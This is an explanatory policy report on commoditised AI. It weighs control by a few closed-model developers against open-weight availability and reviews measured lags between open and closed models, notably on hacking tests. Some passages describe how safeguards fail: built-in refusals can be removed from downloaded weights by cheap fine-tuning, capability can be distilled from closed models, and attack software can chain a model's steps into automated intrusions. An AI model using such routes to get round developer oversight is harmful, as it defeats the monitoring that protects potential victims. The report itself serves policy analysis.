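# Commoditised AI and safety: control by a few developers or widely available capability

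## What commoditised AI means and who controls a model

Commoditised AI is artificial intelligence that several suppliers offer in much the same form, so that buyers switch easily and prices fall towards the cost of running the model. It matters for safety because it changes who can stop a harmful use. Suppose a model can help its user break into computer systems. If only three companies hold it, and they run it on their own machines and rent it to customers, they can watch those customers and cut them off. They can refuse an intruder, but they also decide what everyone else may do with a very useful tool. If anyone can download a free copy, nobody has that power over intruders or other users. People who argue about which arrangement is safer often misunderstand one another, partly because "commoditised" covers several different situations.

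### Training, hosting and release

A language model is a huge collection of numbers called weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that during training an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these weights as text and other data pass through the model, until the model predicts text well. Training takes huge resources and produces a set of files. Anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model. Running it for other people over the internet is called hosting. Customers reach a hosted model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

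A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company able to train one. A model is closed if outsiders can use it only through a service its developer controls, as with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, run them and modify them.

Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source, although company announcements often blur the two. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Some developers do publish everything. The release of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models, included 21.6 terabytes of training data, the code for each step and 380 intermediate versions. Control depends on the weights, though,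 because they are all a person needs to run the model or fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data).

A model that people use over the internet can still be open. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well language models operate particle-physics software, includes four hosted models whose weights anyone can download.

The developer of a closed model still controls access to the weights after release. It can filter requests, keep records, ban accounts, retrain the model to refuse something it used to answer, or shut the model down. This control is sometimes inconvenient for scientists. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study in which models answer survey questions, lists possible drift between versions as a weakness of hosted models, whereas a researcher can keep an open-weight model fixed and rerun it indefinitely. But the ability to change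 a hosted model also lets its developer fix a dangerous one after release. A gatekeeper is a party that can prevent harmful use by refusing, monitoring or withdrawing access, and the developer of a closed model is the clearest example.

Even this gatekeeper's hold is incomplete, because of distillation: training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A rival sends the closed model a great many prompts, keeps the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weights never leave the server, yet some of the capability does. (Copying is a sore subject among developers. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of it, as Kannegieter (2025), in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, recounts.)

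A developer has much less control over a model after releasing its weights. Özcan and colleagues say that a release cannot be undone because people copy and share the files, and that anyone who has them can remove the built-in refusals by fine-tuning, at little cost. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken those refusals by accident. A licence can forbid particular uses, but somebody has to enforce it. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

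A licence gives a developer some control over companies that trade openly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, explains that a business must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it sells access to hosted models and its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already passes it. Moonshot can therefore bargain with Amazon, but it has no comparable means of dealing with somebody who downloads the files and doesn't tell anyone.

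Most of what an open-weight developer can do for safety therefore has to happen before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights. That may well make the model less useful to an attacker at release, but anyone with the weights can try to train the skill back in, and Moonshot would have no way of knowing.

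### Low prices, many suppliers and uncontrolled copies

In economics, a commodity is a good that the market treats as the same no matter who produced it, like corn or crude oil. Products become commoditised when buyers who used to tell them apart come to see them as interchangeable. Sellers then lose the power to set prices, and buyers take whatever is cheapest. Kannegieter writes that in AI, commoditisation means that no firm can create and sustain a lead in performance over its competitors.

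By that test he thought, in March 2025, that commoditisation had not arrived, and later figures point the same way. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from mid-2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. Closed models handled about 80% of the traffic there at an average of $1.86 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), against $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. Buyers would not pay eight times as much for an interchangeable product, so either the last 10% is worth a lot to them or switching is harder than it looks. The same paper notes that users' chat histories do not transfer easily between providers, but it also mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek once the saving was large enough. *Unit economics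 vs the singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes switching costs as already low and predicts that developers will end up competing on price if progress slows.

The economist's definition is too coarse for discussing safety because "commoditised" covers three conditions that need not occur together. Low prices lead to more use of every kind, including harmful use. If there are many suppliers, someone refused by one company can try another. Where copies exist that nobody controls, there may be no company that can refuse a user.

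Low prices do not require open weights. Three closely watched companies could sell access to closed models for almost nothing and still refuse any customer they chose. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, lists both Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's open V3 among strong models costing under $0.40 per million tokens. In August 2026 Alibaba charged overseas customers $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for its flagship Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights it had promised to publish (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November it launched Qwen4-Max for a quarter less, at $1.50 and $4.50, and kept the weights closed (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Kimi K3, which anyone may download, cost $3 and $15 at launch, so price is not a reliable guide to whether a model's weights are open.

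"Many suppliers" can mean many developers or many hosts. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison counted seven companies offering the model through OpenRouter, most of them at exactly Moonshot's own price. K3 had seven hosts but only one developer, and the hosts hardly competed on price, perhaps because the licence requires a large host to get Moonshot's consent before selling the model.

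The number of competing companies has grown too. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, describes Chinese developers building ever larger models while undercutting one another. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measured concentration in the market for running models with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. Two equal firms would score 5,000 and five would score 2,000, so the market went from slightly less concentrated than two equal firms to about as concentrated as five. The index does not distinguish between firms selling open models and firms selling closed ones.

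Who can use an uncontrolled copy of a model depends mostly on its size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) and takes up 1.56 terabytes. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* in Dell's model catalogue lists one compatible Dell machine, a server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has only 753 billion parameters but takes up almost as much space, 1.51 terabytes, because its file averages sixteen bits per weight, while Moonshot stores most weights in about four. Newkirk (2026), in *GLM-5.2*, warns owners of home computers about the "brutal reality" of running it. For now, most people who use an open-weight model of this size do so through a hosting company, and a government could ask the main hosts to stop offering it. That would not prevent a foreign intelligence service, or a criminal group that can afford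 the server, from running its own copy.

Smaller models can run on personal computers. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 12B runs on consumer laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*. In *Running local models is good now*, Boykis (2026) tried a larger model from the same family on a 2022 Mac with 64 gigabytes. She used it to restructure code, write tests and start a small project from scratch, and put its accuracy and speed at about 75% of a frontier model's. That is one programmer's impression from everyday work, not a benchmark result, but it comes from someone who had found earlier local models slow and inaccurate.

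Edge0 (2026), a developer of models for personal computers, reports that its 145-billion-parameter open model runs offline on a compatible laptop, with a peak of 29 gigabytes of memory. That is 1.6 bits of memory per parameter, so either the model is drastically compressed or much of it stays on the disk until the computer needs it. If the model is anywhere near as good as Edge0's own comparisons suggest, people can run a capable model without a hosting company that others could contact about its use.

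### Where current developers stand

Price is a poor indicator of control, so the table below uses only the other two conditions. The rows show how many developers can train a comparable model, and the columns show whether anyone controls the copies.

| | Controlled copies | Uncontrolled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers at this level | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with their strongest models | Nobody at present |
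| Many developers at this level | Alibaba (Qwen4-Max); Google (the cheaper Gemini Flash models) | Moonshot AI (Kimi K3.1 Pro); Z.ai (GLM-5.2); DeepSeek; the K2-Horizon family; Google (Gemma 4); OpenAI (its open-weight models) |

Google appears in three places because companies decide how to release each model separately. Krywko notes that both Google and OpenAI now offer open-weight families but keep their most capable systems on services they control. The top right cell would have an entry if a leading developer published the weights of its best model, or if a thief copied them.

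The line between the rows is a judgement, and Moonshot is hard to place. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights became available to download in early November 2026. Stan quotes a coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.6. A reader who relies heavily on such results could reasonably move Moonshot into the empty cell. It is in the lower row here because, on Moonshot's own figures from July, the earlier K3 trailed Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading public model, on most coding tests, though K3 was better at searching the web. Establishing the size of the remaining gap will require proper measurement.

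Companies also move between columns, as Alibaba did from right to left with Qwen4-Max. It can withhold the weights of each new model, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

### The two considerations

People who favour leaving the strongest models with a few companies argue that some capabilities would do serious damage in the wrong hands. A developer that keeps its model closed can refuse dangerous requests, notice patterns of abuse and withdraw the model if it turns out more dangerous than expected. These safeguards work only while people who are refused have no comparable model to turn to. As Kannegieter notes, a company's safeguards are valuable only if people use that company's models. With few developers, there are also fewer places to monitor and fewer parties who would have to agree to a slowdown or obey an order to stop. Each additional developer makes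 a common rule harder to agree on, and the rule would not reach users who have their own free copies of a model.

The case for wide availability starts from the power that such control gives developers. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, published in June 2026, Asawa and Gonzalez treat concerns about both safety and concentrated power as legitimate. On concentrated power, they argue that a handful of companies with unelected leaders would decide who may use the technology and on what conditions, as these companies have already shown they are willing to do. They also argue that if one of these companies failed, much else would fail with it. The companies employ most of the people who understand the strongest systems. Their warnings about safety may be sincere, but rules based on those warnings could shut out competitors, and outsiders have little means of telling which warnings to believe.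 Open-weight models give everyone else an alternative, which limits what any one company can demand.

In 2020, before the models in the table existed, a user of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much early discussion of AI safety, asked how commoditising AI would affect safety. The user first thought that fierce competition would push companies to cut corners on safety and other public goods, while a monopolist would have the slack to care about them. The user suspected that this effect accounted for most of what was at stake, but also suggested that commoditised AI might attract less research and development, and that the gains might go to consumers instead of shareholders, which would prevent extreme inequality.

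One reply questioned what the user meant by "AI". If the user meant the specialised systems of the day, big technology companies were already competing to give them away. They lost nothing by doing so, because their profits came from the phones, data and advertising around the software. Google, for example, could publish a first-rate image classifier without endangering its advertising revenue. Moonshot's reasons in 2026 look different. It lacks the computing power to serve everyone who wants its model, and, as the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told Krywko, publishing the weights lets other companies spread the model by running it on their own machines. The considerations that the user listed in 2020 all concern competition and profit, not what a stranger might do with a downloaded copy.

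## How far downloadable models trail the best closed ones

A company that keeps its weights private can deny people a capability only until they can download a comparable model. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about three to ten months, and they differ mostly because people tested different things and calculated the lag in different ways.

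### Computing a lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmark tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had scored 150.0. The first closed flagship to match or exceed Kimi's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. On this index, K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind.

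Small differences in score can change this figure a lot. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released thirteen days before K2.6, scored 149.9, a mark GPT-5 had passed exactly eight months earlier. K2.6's extra 1.7 points therefore cut the lag by three months, although Epoch's error range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. The figure also depends on the day it is calculated. By 28 May, K2.6 was 191 days behind Gemini 3 Pro, simply because 38 more days had passed.

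Epoch handles both problems by averaging. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the closed model as clearly better unless the open one came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months under this lenient rule and six months under the stricter rule of the worked example, where the open model needs the higher score.

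In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average lag since January 2023 at about three months. Its calculation gave 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The later estimate of four months is not good evidence that the gap widened, because it lies well inside that interval and the method changed in between. The lag also varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

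All these figures measure how long ago the best closed models were at the level open models have reached now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguishes this lag from the time open models will take to reach today's frontier. A developer deciding whether to withhold a new model needs the second number, which is a forecast. The first is a good guide to it only if open and closed models keep improving at about the same pace.

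### Hacking tests

A general index averages many skills, and the skills that worry governments may spread faster or slower than the average. The most detailed measurement for hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026.

AISI first gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and breaking into websites. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight called for an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

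The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for hacking.

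AISI estimated from these results that open models lag by four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had given a lag of six to ten months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks, and the networks lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly.

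The open models were much cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. Somebody with $85 could make about 70 attempts at the network attack with V4-Pro or one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if some get much further than the average one, and a comparison of average progress doesn't capture that benefit.

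Other measurements of hacking ability put the gap in the same range. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and rated each model by the length of the tasks it could complete, measured by how long they take a human. Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. In the study's data, this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the open models could complete tasks about half as long as the closed ones could. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

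In October 2026 Epoch AI published results from a version of its index that covers only hacking. *Open-weight models*, Epoch's running list of its findings, reports that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had at first given GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Compared with AISI's July figures, Epoch's result might mean that the gap has stopped narrowing. In April two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat them. But the two organisations used different tests, and a difference of a month or two between their estimates is too small to be strong evidence.

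Even within hacking, the lag varies by skill. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The two models were about level on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, with GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5% and Mythos 5 scoring 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour trial, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender looking for bugs to fix mostly needs the first.

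### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag between open and closed models is longer when the test questions are secret. An analysis posted on LessWrong in 2026 used 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, it measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model crossing the same one, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. The recent lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

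The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train harder towards the public tests, or fail to keep the questions out of their training data. Epoch AI gives the same tendency as a reason its figure of four months may be too low. Part of the difference may also arise because people who run private benchmarks often avoid sending the questions to a Chinese developer and use another hosting company, whose copy of the model may work slightly worse. That seems unlikely to account for four months, though it is hard to rule out.

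The LessWrong analysis conflicts with *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) on whether the gap is narrowing. In the LessWrong figures, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. By their count, this time has halved with each era. It was 8.5 months in the second era, which began with OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

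The comparison covers only three eras, and it measures how long open models took to match the first model of each era, even as newer closed models came out. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, so about three more closed models came out while open developers were catching up with Opus 4.5. The LessWrong method also counts the thresholds that those later models were first to cross. Cloutier and colleagues don't fully trust their own scores either. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their combined measure, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

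The gap also depends on what is being tested. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that a popular public index makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are. He expects them to stay close in coding, where public examples are plentiful and a computer can check whether an answer works. Open models were about seven months behind on Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

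| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| LessWrong analysis, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| LessWrong analysis, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match the first closed models of the agent era | 4.8–6 |
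| AISI, models of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4–5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 only | Almost 7 |
| Lyptus Research, via The Decoder | Hacking, by length of task | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6–7 |

Every row counts from when a closed model became available to customers or testers, which is later than when its developer first had it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, it released Fable, the version for general use, 114 days later. An open model that matched Fable four months after its release would then be nearly eight months behind the end of that training. Some closed models are never released, and Epoch's index cannot include a model without public scores. The lag from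 the end of training is the relevant one for judging how long a developer can keep a dangerous ability to itself.

The lag is even longer for people who cannot afford a data-centre server. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, without a hosting company, matched the frontier within a year.

### How followers catch up

Downloadable models catch up partly because training costs are falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips provide more computing power per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less of it for the same result. For language models, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses growth rates of 1.4-fold a year for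 chips and 2.8-fold for algorithms. At those rates, a fixed training budget buys the equivalent of about 3.9 times as much computing power each year.

That is fast, but too slow to explain a lag of a few months. By Epoch's estimates, training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored within two points of it, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as many. At 2.8-fold a year, better algorithms would have cut the number of operations needed by a factor of only about 1.6 in that time. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it is three times too high, GPT-5 still took almost four times as many operations as Kimi K2.5.

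Some of the rest comes from copying methods. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close behind them. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and once a company has shown that something is possible, others know it is worth trying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, with limited information about how it worked. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. The leaders now publish less. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but gave almost no information about GPT-4's architecture, data or algorithms in 2023. The leaders can also copy from open developers, because they can read everything those developers publish.

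Distillation, training on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers much more than leaders. It doesn't need a huge amount of data. Ho cites a distillation of DeepSeek-R1 that used about 4 billion tokens, and estimates that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. Distillation transfers less ability to smaller models. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A distilled model may also do well on the benchmarks its makers had in mind and poorly elsewhere, which would fit the longer lag on private tests.

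Ho guesses, from evidence he calls patchy, that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. That reduction is roughly the size of the unexplained part of the Kimi example. Leading developers can stop followers from distilling a model by keeping it to themselves or selling it only to chosen customers.

Developers who trail the leaders can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Developers first train a base model on a large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions, write code and use tools, which is called post-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". The two models came out about two months apart. Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2's weights, so another company with enough computing power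 and skill could have tried to improve it in the same way.

Abilities also spread when they become cheap to use, whoever owns the weights. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 study of five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The study found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost under $8 in a year and about 60 cents in two. Other estimates vary with the benchmark and the period. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of five- to tenfold a year, and an earlier Epoch AI study found ninefold to 900-fold a year. These estimates are for a fixed level of ability. *The Price of Progress* also found that running the newest and best models had become more expensive, so falling prices for older abilities don't make the newest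 ones affordable to everyone.

### Whether the leaders keep their lead

Falling costs help the leaders as well as the followers. Pilz and colleagues assume that money spent on training buys more performance every year. More people can then afford a given level of performance, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys a better model, which they call the performance effect. If a dangerous ability appears above a certain level of performance, the biggest spender reaches that level first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual, by which time the biggest spender is far beyond it.

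The simplest version of this argument assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. The largest developers widen their lead by raising their spending faster than others do and keeping some of their best methods secret. Renting out a model gives other people its abilities while its developer keeps control, and publishing the weights lets them avoid the cost of training. The lead shrinks if performance hits a ceiling or extra performance stops being useful, because the followers keep improving while the leaders can gain little more.

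Gundlach and colleagues think something like that ceiling is coming. They rely on an empirical rule for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, and 1.7 is the loss that remains however much computation is used. In this model, a "meek" developer always spends $1,000, while a leader starts from the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The leader's advantage in loss grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years and then declines. By year ten it is about 0.09, although the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much. By year twenty it is about 0.01.

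This only partly contradicts Pilz and colleagues, because the same equations make the lag in time grow even as the difference in quality shrinks. The meek developer's effective computing power grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. In year ten the meek model therefore matches the leader's model of about year five, and in year twenty it matches the leader's model of about year ten. The main question is whether a very small difference in loss still affects what a model can do.

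Gundlach and colleagues show that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with several steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish a 32-step attack about 19% of the time, while a model at 90% would finish it about 3% of the time. This may partly explain why GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's simulated network than on the short tasks. Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that their model applies to contests between opponents, where a slight edge can decide who wins, or to AI systems that learn by trial and error instead of imitating human text. Both exceptions matter for hacking, and post-training now relies heavily on trial and error.

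So far the data support Pilz and colleagues' view that the lead will survive. In Epoch's general index, the average gap between the best open and closed models was about 7 points from 2023 to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026. An 8-point gap is not negligible, as it is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leaders are also still raising their spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, close to the rate that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for the leader.

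This isn't a fair test of "Meek Models", because Moonshot and Z.ai spend far more than $1,000. A better test holds the price constant. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were converging quickly with the best models at any price. Their other check, which used parameter count as a stand-in for training cost, was inconclusive, with a gap that seemed constant or growing. CyberGym may offer a small example of a ceiling. GLM-5.3, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored within one percentage point of 84% on it, but GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 were far apart on ExploitBench, where there was more room above their scores.

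The two papers agree on the question that matters most for gatekeeping. Any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach, so a developer that withholds a dangerous model delays the spread of its abilities but doesn't prevent it. A lead over other developers is still useful in other ways.

How long the delay lasts will depend partly on chips. Ho thought in April 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because export controls restrict China's chip supply and its own chip production is behind. Epoch later estimated that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. The lag for downloadable models also depends on whether any developer near the frontier publishes its models' weights. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay titled "Open Source AI is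 the Path Forward" in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a closed model. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing the weights of their best models, the lag could grow by months even if Chinese developers stayed as close to the frontier as they are now.

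## Why a few large developers may be easier to slow and monitor

If open-weight models match the best closed ones at hacking only after four to seven months, then for those months a handful of companies are the only suppliers of the newest abilities. The safety case for leaving those abilities with them has five premises:

1. Dangerous abilities appear first in the models of a few developers.
2. Those developers control who can use the models.
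3. They can detect misuse.
4. They are willing to act on what they detect, or a government can make them.
5. The people they refuse have no equally good substitute.

If all five conditions hold, the developers can prevent a good deal of harm until others catch up. The argument depends on every one of them, because a company that spots every intruder achieves very little if the intruder can get the same help elsewhere the same day.

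### Kraakman's conditions

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) studied this kind of arrangement and asked when the law should hold third parties liable for misconduct they could have prevented. For example, an accountant who neither planned a fraud nor profited from it can stop it by refusing to sign false accounts. The threat of liability pushes third parties to withhold support that the wrongdoer needs.

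*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes four conditions that Kraakman set for gatekeeping. There must be serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter. The gatekeeper must lack adequate private incentives to prevent it. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them. Finally, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties.

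AI developers meet some of these conditions better than others. Penalties do little to deter a spy working for a foreign government or a thief nobody can identify. Developers have a strong commercial reason to stop a rival from distilling their models, but a weaker one to turn away a paying customer who harms strangers. Detecting misuse costs them fairly little because every request already passes through their machines, though it leads to wrongful refusals and lost privacy for innocent users. The condition about market alternatives, which restates the premise about substitutes in legal terms, is the problematic one.

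Kraakman also distinguished three roles. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, a chaperone supervises a client through a long and close relationship, and a whistleblower alerts the authorities. AI developers try to do all three, but they are poorly placed to be chaperones because, unlike an accountant who knows the client's business, they may know little more about a user than an email address and a payment card. Zittrain saw the same difficulty with early online bulletin boards, whose operators could not easily judge whether everything their customers posted was true.

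Zittrain's account also includes a close parallel to open weights. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose file-sharing software many people used to copy music and films illegally. The ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software, because the newest versions worked without any central service that a court could shut down. Zittrain expected regulators to next ask software makers to keep the power to recall or change their products after sale. AI developers already have that power over closed models, but they give it up when they release a model's weights.

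### Where dangerous abilities appear first

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that new and world-changing abilities are most likely to appear first at the frontier, where society will be least prepared for them. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, also expect that frontier systems will often be the first to have dangerous abilities. The big jumps in hacking ability that AISI recorded in April 2026 fit this pattern, since they came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

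But the number of frontier developers may not stay small. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) points out that governments have relied on the huge cost of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to limit the number of leading companies. If progress came from other methods, he argues, many more companies could produce frontier models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a partial example, since post-training alone brought it level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one hacking skill but not on another.

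Dangerous abilities could also appear first outside general-purpose models. Ritchie and colleagues treat AI tools trained on biological sequences as a separate source of risk. Smaller groups can sometimes build such tools. For example, an academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

Software that outsiders build around a model also adds to the danger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes free programs, such as PentAGI, that link a model's separate steps into a more or less automatic attack. A developer can test its model carefully before release and still miss what people will be able to do with it using better software.

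None of this disproves the premise for hacking with general-purpose models, where the leading developers have been months ahead on every measurement so far. The premise is weaker for biology.

### Monitoring, step by step

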